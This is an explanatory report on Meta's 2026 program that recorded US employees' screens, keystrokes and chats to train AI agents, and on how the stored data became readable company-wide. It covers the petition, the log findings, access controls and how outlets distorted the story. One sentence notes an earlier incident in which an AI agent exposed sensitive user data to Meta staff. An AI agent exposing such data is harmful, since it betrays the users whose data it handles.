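# The June 2026 exposure of private staff chats by Meta's employee-tracking program for AI training

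## What the tracking program recorded and why

On 22 June 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paused a program that recorded its employees' computer activity to train artificial intelligence. Landymore reported in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*, for the technology site Futurism, that staff had learned that day from an internal security notice that anyone at the company could open the records, including private conversations. According to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), Meta said the program would stay on hold while it investigated.

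Meta announced the program, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), in April 2026 and stopped it about two months later. Some coverage, including Outlook Business (2026), calls it the "Model Compatibility Initiative".

### Why Meta wanted the recordings

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, for example by operating software, instead of only answering questions. To book a meeting room through a web form, an agent has to find the right field, open a menu, pick an entry, notice that the page has rejected the date, and correct it. Language models learn mostly from written text, which contains very little about these steps. A manual might tell the reader to select a department from the menu, but hardly anyone writes down where the pointer went or what they did when the menu closed too early.

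Developers can train models to operate computers using computer-use data, which records a person's keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements together with what is on the screen. The simplest way to use such data is imitation learning. Developers show a model the screen at some moment, have it predict what the person did next, and adjust the model whenever the prediction is wrong. After enough examples, the model can produce a sensible next action on a screen that was not in the recordings. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) noted in September that Meta had not explained how it used the MCI data or whether it had trained any model on it.

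Recordings like these are scarce. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data-labelling company Scale AI, told an interviewer in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* connected this remark to MCI. Scale had built its business on collecting workflow data from contractors. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and put Wang in charge of Meta's new superintelligence team.

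Other companies were looking for workplace data too. OpenAI had reportedly begun asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, with the confidential parts removed (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, Fortune). But a finished spreadsheet doesn't show the clicking that produced it, which an agent would need to copy.

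Meta told staff in an internal announcement, quoted by Business Standard, that AI models were good at research and coding but "still lack some of the basic ways that humans use computers", such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a larger plan in a separate memo, in which "our agents primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. He also wanted agents to notice each time a person had felt the need to step in and do better the next time, which they could learn only from a record of people at work. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the first report on MCI, drew on both the announcement and Bosworth's memo.

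### What one recorded action contains

In an invented example of what such a tool picks up, an employee in California has Google Chat open. A colleague in Dublin has just written, "I'm having surgery on the 14th, could you take over the launch?" The employee clicks on the reply box, types "Of course, good luck" and presses Enter.

The program first logs the name of the application, Google Chat, which shows the developers what kind of task this is. It then logs the pointer's movement and the location of the click. On its own, a location such as 600 pixels from the left edge of the screen doesn't show what the person clicked. The program then logs the keys pressed: the letters of the reply, any backspaces, and Enter. All of this data describes only the person in California.

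The screen snapshot, by contrast, is meant to give a model the context to connect the click at those coordinates with a reply box. To do that, it has to capture the window as it looked, which in a chat means the whole visible conversation. It therefore includes the colleague's message about surgery and any earlier messages still on the screen. Reuters described the snapshots as occasional, so many clicks would have come without one. But a single snapshot of a chat holds many messages, so the tool didn't need to capture each one as it arrived.

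The colleague in Dublin never had MCI on their computer, but the tool could still record their messages. Meta told staff in a question-and-answer document that if an employee outside the United States chats or emails with an American colleague running the tool, "that activity would be captured", according to Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold told Reuters that the company had notified staff abroad in the interest of transparency, and that the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens.

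That may well describe what interested Meta, but it offers little reassurance about what Meta stored, because the snapshot that explains a click also contains the content. People tell their colleagues about operations and sick children because these affect the work, so the message in the example was not private business done on a work laptop.

### The April announcement

Bosworth sent his memo on Monday 20 April 2026. The next day, a staff AI research scientist announced MCI in an internal channel for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's AI models. The scientist said it would let every employee help improve the models "simply by doing their daily work", Reuters reported.

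The sources differ slightly on where the data was going. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* places the models in the Agent Transformation Accelerator, Meta's new name for its "AI for Work" effort. Reuters more cautiously reports that Bosworth wrote about that effort without explaining how Meta would train the agents, and that spokesperson Andy Stone then acknowledged that MCI data would be among the inputs. The safest reading is that the model-building unit ran the collection and the workplace-agent effort was one recipient of the data.

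MCI covered US-based staff, both full-time employees and contingent workers, according to Entrepreneur's *This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable*. A pop-up on the work laptop asked each person to enable the tool, which then ran on a pre-approved list of applications and websites. Phones were out of scope. The list included:

- Gmail and Google Chat
- Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant
- VS Code, a program in which engineers write software

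It was a long list. Meta later shared a version with staff that ran to more than 200 apps and websites, Allwork.Space reported, and RTÉ names Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack among the sites. So the tool did not follow people everywhere on their machines, but it is hard to think of an ordinary office task that would have fallen outside it. (Employees who examined the tool's logs later said that it also collected kinds of data Meta had not announced.)

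Employees were particularly worried about Gmail, since many of them read personal email at work. In messages that Platformer obtained, Bosworth replied that Gmail was "an approved context" and that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. Following that advice would protect a bank statement in a private inbox, but not a conversation with a manager about medical leave, which belongs on a work account.

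Employees had no choice about the tracking, though the pop-up may give the impression that they did. The top-rated comment under the announcement asked how to opt out, and Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Employees answered with crying, shocked and angry emoji, and a petition followed.

The only real exemption was for employees in Europe, which Platformer attributed to privacy law and worker protections there. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that at the federal level in the US "there is no limit on worker surveillance", and that state laws require at most that employers tell workers in broad terms about the monitoring. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto, whom Reuters also consulted, thought European law would probably prohibit it. German courts, for instance, allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances,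 such as suspicion of a serious crime.

Meta's American staff agree to monitoring on their work devices when they join, Biometric Update notes, and a source told Business Insider that the company had done some monitoring for years. But employers have historically used logging and screenshots to look for misconduct, Ajunwa said. A company looking for misconduct has little use for recordings of normal behavior. MCI was meant to capture normal behavior, so Meta had a reason to record everyone all the time and to keep the recordings.

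### Why employees and not contractors

At a company-wide meeting in late April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained to staff why he preferred recording them to paying contractors to perform office tasks in front of a recorder. Hiring contractors for such work was Scale's line of business, and it would have kept real conversations out of the data. The labor-focused media organization More Perfect Union released leaked audio of the meeting in May, a day before Meta began notifying about 8,000 people that it was laying them off, according to Common Dreams.

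In the recording, which eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* describes, Zuckerberg argued that AI models learn "from watching really smart people do things" and that the average intelligence of Meta's employees was "significantly higher" than that of the people a company can get through contractors. The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI* adds the competitive argument that a model trained on the real work of senior engineers should improve at coding faster than rivals could match. Zuckerberg also told staff that it was "not strategically in your interest" for the company to explain this in its usual detail.

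This argument has some merit. Imitation learning copies whatever is in the recordings, including bad habits, so it matters whose work is recorded. Real work is also more varied than staged tasks. A contractor following a script, for example, never has to work out why a software release broke the login page.

But the argument fits poorly with what Meta had told staff about the program's purpose. Choosing from a dropdown menu or clicking "Save" doesn't take a brilliant engineer, and a contractor could do it equally well. If the intelligence of the staff matters, the valuable part of the recording must be their judgment, such as which file an engineer opens first when something breaks, what she asks the AI assistant, and how she replies to a colleague who disagrees. Those things are in the content on the screen, so Zuckerberg's reason for choosing employees is also a reason to want that content,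 which Arnold later said was not the tool's focus. Perhaps Meta wanted the clicks and also hoped to capture the judgment.

Saving money may also have been a motive, though it does not appear in any of the quoted remarks. Contractors charge for every task they record, whereas employees were going to do their daily work anyway.

### The safeguards Meta promised

Stone told Reuters that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. He also said that safeguards protected "sensitive content", but did not say which types of data the tool would leave out.

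Meta responded to the backlash with a follow-up memo on the day of the announcement, according to *Meta employees freak out at training their replacements* (Heath, 2026), from the newsletter Sources. Meta acknowledged "a lot of concern" and said that the tool would not read files or attachments. The company also said it would mask screen content during training so that the model could not memorize it, and would keep the raw data under "very tight access control". Landymore reported that Bosworth also said the data would be "tightly controlled".

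Bosworth also told staff that MCI had completed a privacy review. In these reviews, Meta checks how a project will handle personal data and sets standards that the project must meet. Platformer reported that Bosworth answered "The usual kind?" when an employee asked what kind of review it was.

Meta described another protection to staff in the question-and-answer document that Allwork.Space quotes. It said it would "dissociate" the data from information identifying the employee, which also meant that it could not look up one person's records or delete them on request.

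These promises address different risks, and most do not protect employees from coworkers seeing their data. The promise about purpose restricts what Meta as a company does with the data. Masking addresses the risk that a model might repeat what was on an employee's screen, but as Meta described it, masking happens during training, so the raw recording exists before then. Even if the program does not read files and attachments, a snapshot can still show a document that is open on the screen. Removing an employee's name does little to anonymize a conversation, since people address each other by name and mention their teams, managers and plans.

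Access control was the only promised safeguard that would directly block a curious colleague from reading someone's chats.

### How access to stored data works

A Hive table is a table in a data warehouse that runs on Apache Hive, software that Facebook engineers originally wrote for storing and querying very large datasets. It resembles a spreadsheet with perhaps billions of rows, spread across many machines. Users search it with short queries, such as one for every row from 3 June in which the application is Google Chat. The volume of data offers little protection, because someone with permission to query a table can find one conversation in it without reading the rest.

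An access control list (ACL) is attached to a piece of data and names the people or groups who may open it. When a user sends a query, the software checks the list and either runs the query or blocks it. Administrators usually enter groups instead of individuals because people change teams. A group takes up one line whether it contains six researchers or everyone with a company login, so one wrong entry can open a table to tens of thousands of people.

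Derived data is data produced by processing other data, such as a transcript made from a recording. With screen snapshots, a program might read the text out of each image and write it to a new table, with columns for the time, the sender and the message. The new table is far easier to search than the images, which makes it useful but can also make it more revealing. It often has its own access control list, so strict limits on access to the snapshots do not protect the extracted text unless a person or program applies the same limits to the new table.

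An employee filed a SEV about the MCI data. Outlook Business explains that SEV is short for "severity" and refers to an internal report that Meta employees file when something goes seriously wrong, graded from 0, the worst, to 5.

Exposure means that people who should not be able to open data can open it, whether or not anyone does. Access means opening or querying the data. To find out whether anyone accessed exposed data, the company needs a log of who opened what.

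## Warnings and concessions before the exposure

Employees began asking about the risks within days of the April announcement. Platformer reported that they asked how Meta would keep the tool from capturing their own health and financial information and the personal details of Meta's users, which can appear on employees' screens during ordinary work. Bosworth's curt replies did little to calm them. "Your callousness to the concerns of your own employees is concerning," one person wrote back, according to Common Dreams.

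Zuckerberg tried to reassure staff at the company-wide meeting on 30 April by telling them that "no human is looking at or watching" what they did on their computers. That may well have been true at the time, but it did not address what a curious coworker would be able to do with the recordings.

### The petition

Employees began circulating a petition in early May, judging by Futurism's retelling of a WIRED report. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reported that they posted flyers for it in at least five US offices on 12 May. Staff found the flyers in meeting rooms and restrooms and by the vending machines, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). The flyers called MCI an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects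 workers who organize over their working conditions.

In the *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*, employees demanded that Zuckerberg and Meta's leadership not collect any of their computer-use data for AI training, including screen content, keystrokes and mouse movements. They wanted the commitment to cover full-time staff, contingent workers and interns. They asked for this rather than for better masking or tighter access, so Meta would have had no recordings to secure if it had agreed.

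The petitioners complained that when employees asked which privacy reviews the program had gone through, nobody gave them a completed one. They specifically mentioned the "people data review", which they said was required for processing employee data. Bosworth had told staff in April that the project had completed a privacy review, which he described as "the usual kind". Both accounts can be true, since Meta could have completed a review without showing it to the employees who asked. Bosworth's description also left open whether Meta had done the review specific to employee data.

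The review might have shown employees which groups could open the recordings. Without it, they had only the promise of "very tight access control" in the April memo that Heath obtained. In May, Meta was assembling a new team of around 2,000 people, Applied AI and Engineering, which would use the tracking data to build AI tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a republished New York Times story. Most of that team may never have needed the raw recordings, but ordinary employees had no way to tell how many people could open them.

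The petitioners also claimed that Meta had let executives opt out, which they took as a sign that the leadership had limited confidence in its own safeguards. They named no executives and cited no document, and Bosworth had told staff that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. Even if the claim is true, Meta may have exempted executives for reasons unrelated to privacy, since they handle lawsuits, acquisitions and unpublished financial results. But that would still partly support the petitioners' point, because it would mean that someone at Meta expected the tool to capture confidential material and did not want to rely on the safeguards to deal with it.

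The petition's main prediction was that the way the collection worked made it "inevitable" that Meta would collect and store sensitive information, such as Social Security numbers and protected health information. The petitioners also warned of "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure", and pointed to California privacy law and two earlier failures at Meta, one involving user passwords and the other an AI agent.

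The reasoning behind "inevitable" holds up. Meta's approved list limited which applications the tool recorded, but not what employees could type in them. An employee who emails an accountant from Gmail may well type a Social Security number. Software can catch some of this, for example by deleting any nine digits in the usual grouping, but health information has no such pattern. A filter would have to distinguish "I'm having surgery on the 14th" from "this code needs surgery". Meta had told staff that the tool would not read files or attachments and that it would mask screen content during training, measures that the petitioners called "vague". As Meta described them, neither would keep a Social Security number typed into an email out of the stored recordings. Even if Meta also filtered the recordings, no filter of this kind catches everything, and this one would have had to process the daily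 work of most of Meta's American staff.

### How many employees signed

The published signature counts fit a single total that rose quickly and then slowed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 20 May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By early June the figure was more than 1,500, which Tolomia (2026) credited to the BBC in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* gives the same number, quite possibly from the same count. Bansal reported over 1,600 on 17 June, five days before Meta paused the program. These are all minimums, so the exact pace is uncertain.

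Two larger numbers from May count likes and views rather than signatures. More than 2,000 people liked a post in which Mack Ward, a software engineer, urged colleagues to sign. Nearly 20,000 saw a post by an engineer who called the screen recording an invasion of privacy.

Even 1,600 signatures represented only about 2% of Meta's 78,000 employees. That share probably understates how many objected, because signatories had to give their names and job titles while Meta was laying off a tenth of its staff. The employees who told the Times about the flyers would not let the paper identify them because they feared retaliation.

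### What employees found in the tool's logs

The petitioners had based their arguments on Meta's description of the tool. Another employee examined what it was recording by analyzing MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. She posted the results internally, and other employees replicated them. Paul and Sterling described her findings for Reuters on 29 May.

According to her analysis, Meta had attached MCI to the data security software already on employees' computers. This gave the tool access to several kinds of data that Meta had not announced:

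- changes to an employee's code
- the times at which the computer went to sleep and woke up
- the addresses of web pages the employee visited
- anything the employee copied and pasted

The tool then stored this material less securely, in unencrypted form, she found.

The clipboard is probably the most worrying item, because people copy and paste passwords, bank details and whole paragraphs from documents. Copied text also moves between applications, so if the tool recorded everything on the clipboard, it could have picked up text from a program that was not on the approved list. A person checking the list would have had no reason to expect this.

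The employee instead thought that so much data would let Meta build "a complete behavioral model" of how an office worker does the job, including which document to paste from and what to do next. Such a model would go well beyond the dropdown menus mentioned in Meta's announcement.

Arnold, the Meta spokesperson, called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the individual claims. The post later disappeared, and he would not say whether Meta had removed it. The unencrypted storage is therefore an employee's finding, which Meta disputed and Reuters did not independently establish. A blanket denial is weak evidence against results that several people replicated, but if they all repeated the same AI-assisted analysis, they could have repeated its mistakes.

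Reuters had firmer evidence, from Meta itself, that the program reached further than the April announcement suggested. Arnold confirmed the approximate length of the list of more than 200 applications and websites, and Meta acknowledged in a question-and-answer document that the program captured messages from colleagues abroad.

This last admission drew objections from privacy advocates in Europe, where Meta had not installed the tool. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that even limited or indirect capture of European employees' data could violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The law's principle of purpose limitation, for example, bars companies from collecting personal data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. Sardeli argued that employees write chats to do their jobs, and that feeding those chats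 to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called it "essential" that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, investigate.

Meta told the commission that the tool was not primarily meant to collect data about European employees or to record what was on the screen. Even if that is true, it does not protect people whose messages end up in the data, because a message stored by accident can still be read.

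### What encryption would have prevented

Meta may have stored the data unencrypted, but that very likely had little to do with the whole company being able to open it a few weeks later.

Encryption at rest means storing data in a scrambled form that can't be read without a secret key. It protects against people who get hold of the stored files without going through the software that manages them, such as a thief who steals a laptop or an intruder who copies files straight off a server.

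A coworker who queries a table does go through the software. Suppose Meta had encrypted a table containing the invented message about surgery on the 14th, and someone had mistakenly put every employee on its access control list. When the coworker sends a query, the software finds the coworker on the list, fetches the scrambled rows, unscrambles them with the key and displays the message. The encryption works as intended, and the coworker doesn't notice it.

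A stricter design could have helped. A company can encrypt a sensitive table and keep the key in a separate system with its own access list, so that reading the table takes two permissions. If the table's access list is wrong, unauthorized people see only scrambled text, unless the key's list has the same mistake.

The location of the unencrypted files also matters, but Paul and Sterling do not specify it. An ordinary employee would most easily have examined the logs on her own laptop. If she did so, her finding shows what a thief or malware could read on that machine, but little about how Meta protected the data after collecting it centrally.

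### The June concessions

On 2 June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, sent staff a memo that loosened the program. *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) reported that employees could now pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption. The team behind the tool had made "several optimizations" to reduce the drain on laptop batteries. Employees had also complained about the tool's data use, which exhausted some people's monthly home internet allowance within days.

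Kasriel wrote that Meta had heard employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and control over when the tool was recording. He said the company remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch", which had gone through "several layers of risk review". So he presented the changes as a response to employees' concerns rather than a fix for anything Meta considered unsafe.

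Reports differ on who could get an exemption. According to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, the memo gave no criteria for approval. Tolomia, citing Engadget, lists remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who can't easily keep a laptop plugged in, and employees who regularly handle sensitive information. The Next Web relied on Reuters's account of the memo, so Engadget may have had more detail.

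Exempting people who handle sensitive information was the most useful of these changes, because it kept some of the riskiest material out of the dataset. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with Kasriel's confidence in the existing protections, since employees who work with sensitive content all day would not have needed it if those protections were reliable.

The pause was a weaker protection. It helped only employees who remembered to press the button before opening something private, such as a tax return. A colleague in Dublin had no such button and could not tell whether the person in California had pressed theirs. The pause also did not affect the six weeks of recordings Meta already had, which the company had said it could not search or delete for individual employees.

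Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information, also describes Meta as strengthening the program's privacy protections, and heise online's *After protests* mentions additional data protection measures. Neither article explains what these were. They could have included tighter limits on who could open the stored data, but none of the changes that news outlets described in any detail tightened those limits.

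The concessions did not end the opposition. The petition stayed open, and Bansal reported a somewhat higher count two weeks later. In London, where employees did not have the tool on their own computers, one worker changed their display name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began signing up colleagues with United Tech and Allied Workers, a British union branch. The worker told Bansal that people had accepted the risk of layoffs in return for high pay, but "invasive monitoring" and the other changes had made them ready to organize.

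### Which warnings were predictions

Almost any large dataset might leak, so a general warning that something could go wrong deserves little credit when something does. The June failure was fairly specific. Meta had stored sensitive material about its employees, and people inside the company who should not have had access to it could open it.

The petitioners predicted that the program would collect health information and Social Security numbers, and they explained that its method of collection made this unavoidable. Quartz (2026) lists private conversations among the data that became accessible in June, along with, by one employee's account, personal tax and medical records. American tax records usually carry a Social Security number, so if that employee was right, the petitioners were right about both kinds of data.

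The petitioners' warning about "unauthorized disclosure" was much vaguer and would hardly count as one on its own. But they also cited a March incident involving an AI agent, in which Meta had exposed sensitive user data to its own employees, so they were evidently thinking about exposure inside the company as well as theft by outsiders. They did not suggest how internal exposure would happen with MCI.

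Encrypting the files would not have kept out a coworker whom the access list let in, so the log analysis did not predict the June failure, even if all its findings were correct. Its findings about clipboard contents and web addresses, like Meta's admission about messages from abroad, did show how much data could be exposed and how many people that would affect. The complaints about batteries and the fear of training one's own replacement concerned other problems.

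None of the reported warnings mentioned a faulty access list. The petitioners came closest when they objected that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review, the document most likely to state who could open the data.

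## What the exposed data contained

Meta's public statement on 22 June did not describe the data that employees could open. The fullest list comes from internal documentation about the incident, which Paul and Singh quoted for Reuters the same day. It has four entries:

- "full prompts and transcriptions"
- "private conversations"
- "people & performance data"
- "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)"

Business Insider obtained internal screenshots that mention private conversations, performance-related information and transcriptions, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). WIRED saw and reported on the internal security notice in which a Meta engineer warned colleagues. Landymore, who drew on both outlets, writes that the notice mentioned prompts, transcriptions, performance data and private conversations.

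The three outlets' lists are so similar that the outlets probably saw the same text, or copies of it, so the lists are not three separate confirmations. They are about as reliable as the person at Meta who wrote the original. That is still fairly good evidence, since an engineer reporting an incident to colleagues has little reason to invent categories, and The Next Web noted that Meta "did not dispute the substance" of the reports. But the engineer was writing for people who already knew the jargon, and Ticong (2026), in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, notes that the documentation did not spell out every category.

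### Prompts and transcriptions

A prompt is the text a person types to an AI system. Landymore writes "full AI prompts", while Reuters's quotation lacks the word "AI". Landymore is almost certainly right, because Meta's assistant Metamate was on the list of recorded applications.

Employees may tell an assistant things they would tell few colleagues. For example, someone who wants help making an email to a manager sound less angry will usually paste in the angry version. If the exposed prompts were "full", a coworker could have read that whole email, not just a log entry showing when someone had used Metamate.

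Full prompts are also hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg had told staff about the recordings. DIGIT quoted him as saying, "Content is sort of stripped out as much as is possible." That wording allowed for some content to remain, but an employee who heard it would hardly have expected Meta to keep complete prompts.

The transcriptions are harder to interpret because none of the reports explains what Meta was transcribing. The word usually refers to speech, such as a recorded meeting or a request dictated to an assistant, but the reports don't mention a microphone. The tool could still have captured a meeting transcript that was open in a window. The transcriptions could instead be text that a program extracted from the screen snapshots, which would make them derived data. Given how the tool worked, this seems at least as likely as recorded speech.

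A meeting transcript would expose everyone who spoke, including people who did not have the tool. Text taken from snapshots could contain anything an employee had open in a recorded application.

### Private conversations

"Private" could describe either a conversation's subject or its setting, such as a one-to-one chat rather than a channel that any employee can join. Two coworkers who message each other about a broken printer are having a private conversation only in the second sense. It is unclear from the quoted documentation which sense the engineer meant.

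It also doesn't name the applications, so the category could cover emails as well as chats. The category might even include exchanges with Metamate, although prompts have their own entry.

In any of these cases, an exposed conversation affects at least two people. In the invented example, a coworker who found the chat would learn about the Dublin colleague's surgery. Longer exchanges could show who was looking for another job or what a team thought of its manager.

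The exposed chats could also show who was organizing against the program. Some employees spoke anonymously to The New York Times about the petition flyers. If they had also discussed the flyers in an application the program recorded, those messages might have been in the exposed data.

### Performance data and sensitivity ratings

The petitioners had also referred to a "people data review", so "people data" is probably Meta's term for information about its staff in general. "Performance" probably means how well employees do their jobs, since it appears next to "people", though it could refer to software. Ynetnews' *Meta's AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers' sensitive data* calls it "employee evaluation data". None of the reports explains whether this meant final ratings, draft reviews or managers' notes.

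The performance data could have ended up in the recordings even if Meta kept its promise not to use them to assess employees, because a manager who wrote a review in a recorded application would have put it there unintentionally. This would expose the employee under review rather than the manager whose computer was running the tool. The May layoffs made this more sensitive, because some managers may well have been writing about who should stay.

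No outlet explains what DSS stands for. The ratings most likely describe data rather than people, because large companies often label their data by how carefully staff must handle it. Facebook's *Scalable data classification for security and privacy* describes plans for software that would classify "the sensitivity level of data" as well as its type. Gagne and Mazzeo (2025) explained in *Data Classification at Scale*, a Meta conference talk, that the company labels data to support its rules on access, deletion and permitted uses. A scale from 1 to 4 would fit such a system, though no outlet says which end is more sensitive.

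The quoted words don't make clear why ratings appear in a list of exposed data. The tables may have had a column with a numerical rating for each message or document. A rating reveals little about a person by itself, but a coworker could sort by it to find the most sensitive rows. Or the engineer may have meant that the exposed data had ratings ranging from 1 to 4. That would be considerably worse, because Meta would have left data from its most sensitive grade open to the whole company.

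### Keystrokes and screen images

None of the four entries mentions keystrokes, clicks or screen snapshots. WIRED wrote that the exposed data was "believed to include" keystrokes and screen content.

Other accounts were less cautious. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review* (2026), an internal review found that keystroke and screen-capture data was far more accessible than Meta intended. The OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, also lists keystrokes as exposed. Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes* adds "activity records" to the contents Business Insider reported.

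These accounts may be right, but none cites a document that Reuters, WIRED or Business Insider had not seen. They may rest only on the assumption that whatever MCI collected was also exposed. Malwarebytes is also unreliable on the order of events. It says Meta scaled the program back after the exposure became public, but Kasriel's concessions came almost three weeks earlier.

If the exposed tables included keystrokes, they would also have contained text that employees typed and then deleted. Unlike a sent message, this is text the employee never chose to let anyone read. Malwarebytes warns that a leak of keystroke data could reveal drafts and the sequences people type when they log in.

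Ramirez (2026) reported in *Meta Stops Employee Tracking Program Over Security Concerns* that Kasriel told employees some data derived from MCI had become accessible to more people than intended. If he meant "derived" in the technical sense, the exposed tables held processed material, such as text extracted from snapshots, which would fit the entry for transcriptions. But he could also have meant anything that came out of the program, including raw keystrokes, so his statement is only a weak hint about what the tables held. WIRED's "believed to include" is still the best description of the evidence.

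### The figure of 45,000 tables

WIRED reports that the notice concerned employee data across 45,000 Hive tables. AskFuzz's *Meta suspends AI program after employee data leak* repeats the figure and describes the data as "breached". Ynetnews instead gives 45,000 as the total number of tables in Meta's database systems.

Meta very likely has far more than 45,000 tables in total. Meta (2025), in a post on its engineering blog, described a data warehouse that holds exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), with millions of data flows a day. The 45,000 figure more plausibly counts the tables in which the engineer had found exposed employee data.

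Even on that reading, it reveals little about how many people or messages were involved. A Hive table can hold ten rows left over from a test or billions of rows of chat. The same message can also appear in several tables, because engineers copy and process data in stages. The message about surgery might be in one table as part of a snapshot, in another as extracted text, in a third as a cleaned training example, and in a fourth that a researcher made for an experiment. In a post on how it tracks sensitive data, Meta (2025) wrote that dozens of different systems can process data for even a simple feature.

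Suppose, as an invented example, that Meta's software made a new table every day for each of 200 recorded applications. After 60 days, there would be 12,000 tables, or 48,000 if it also kept separate tables for each of four processing stages. Another engineer could have stored the same recordings, with the same number of exposed messages, in just four tables, one for each stage, with columns for the date and the application.

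Kasriel's "some" is no more precise. It doesn't contradict the notice, since 45,000 tables could be a small part of everything Meta had made from the recordings. None of the reports gives the number of employees whose data appeared in the tables, the number of distinct messages, or the dates they covered, all of which are needed to estimate the scale of the exposure.

### The claim about tax and medical records

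Business Standard reported that employees feared the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, among other things. No outlet reported finding these in the exposed data. Several reported that tax and medical records were exposed, but they appear to have relied on a single comment by an employee.

In the discussion of the incident report, an employee asked for a deeper investigation. "I have accessed both personal tax and medical information through my work computer," the employee wrote, as quoted by Paul and Singh, adding that many thousands of colleagues had done the same. The employee also wrote that Meta had told staff it would protect this data and use it only for valid business purposes after "aggressive filtering".

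The employee was describing what they had opened on their own laptop, and was reasonably worried about what the tool might have picked up. They did not say they had found a tax return or a medical record in the exposed tables. Reuters also corrected the sentence introducing the quotation, changing "document said" to "documentation showed". This small change makes it clearer that the quotation was an employee's comment in a discussion, not a finding by the people handling the incident.

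The story's meaning changed as other outlets retold it. Quartz listed "personal tax and medical records" among the information that had become broadly accessible, "per one employee's account". It presented material that the employee had opened on a laptop as material that the whole company could open. HR Brew's *Meta's employee tracking AI tool put on hold after exposing sensitive data* then cited Quartz for the exposure of "one employee's personal tax and medical records", turning a general worry into a claim about a particular person's files.

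Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) reprinted the Reuters report with a new subheading that described tax and medical information as "reportedly accessible across the company". The report itself does not support this. TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* opens with a summary saying the program allegedly collected tax and medical information "in unencrypted form", which merges the employee's comment with a separate Reuters story from May about storage. TechRadar quotes the employee further down, so a careful reader could spot the difference.

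Ynetnews went further than other outlets, stating as fact that the exposed information included medical and financial details that workers had entered "on their personal computers", although MCI ran on work laptops. It also called the incident's SEV 2 rating Meta's second-highest severity level, but it is the third-highest because the scale starts at 0.

Ramirez wrote more cautiously that such information "could have been affected", and Ticong noted that nobody had confirmed it was in the exposed records.

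A tax return would have been exposed only if an employee viewed it in an application on the approved list while the tool was running, the tool recorded its contents, Meta's filters missed them, and they were stored in one of the exposed tables. The usual US filing deadline, 15 April, had passed before Meta announced MCI, so many employees would have finished their returns by then.

Health information could be captured more easily, through ordinary messages. Two months of recordings almost certainly contained some, and the exposed conversations probably included a fair amount of it. But no report shows that anyone found a medical record or a tax return in the tables. The petitioners' prediction that Meta would end up storing Social Security numbers is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, whereas Quartz's version would have been strong evidence for it.

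### What "leak" means in these accounts

Landymore wrote that employee information "was leaked internally" and explained that any employee could access it. IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) refers to "Shocking Leaks of Private Staff Chats" in its headline but opens with the milder phrase "a privacy scare". Someone who saw only the headline could easily think the chats had been posted online or passed to a newspaper.

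In both accounts, the leak made chats readable inside Meta. Engadget's headline describes Meta "pausing" the program after it "let the whole company see sensitive data" (Washenko, 2026). No report shows that anyone published the chats outside Meta, and none quotes from them. The Next Web attributes the exposure to a permissions problem, not an attack from outside.

The staff messages that leaked to the press were employees' discussion of the exposure, not the private chats that MCI had recorded. Business Insider obtained a screenshot of a message that one employee wrote in an internal group that Monday, which said, "I am incensed." Reuters obtained the incident documentation.

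## How the data became open to the whole company

Meta knew about the exposure four days before most of its employees did. Ticong reports that the company discovered it on Thursday 18 June, addressed it within four hours, and later had to restrict access further. According to Landymore's account of WIRED's report, Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who had defended the program's privacy protections in his 2 June memo, told staff on Monday 22 June that the company had discovered and resolved the issue the week before, but that the initial fix hadn't worked.

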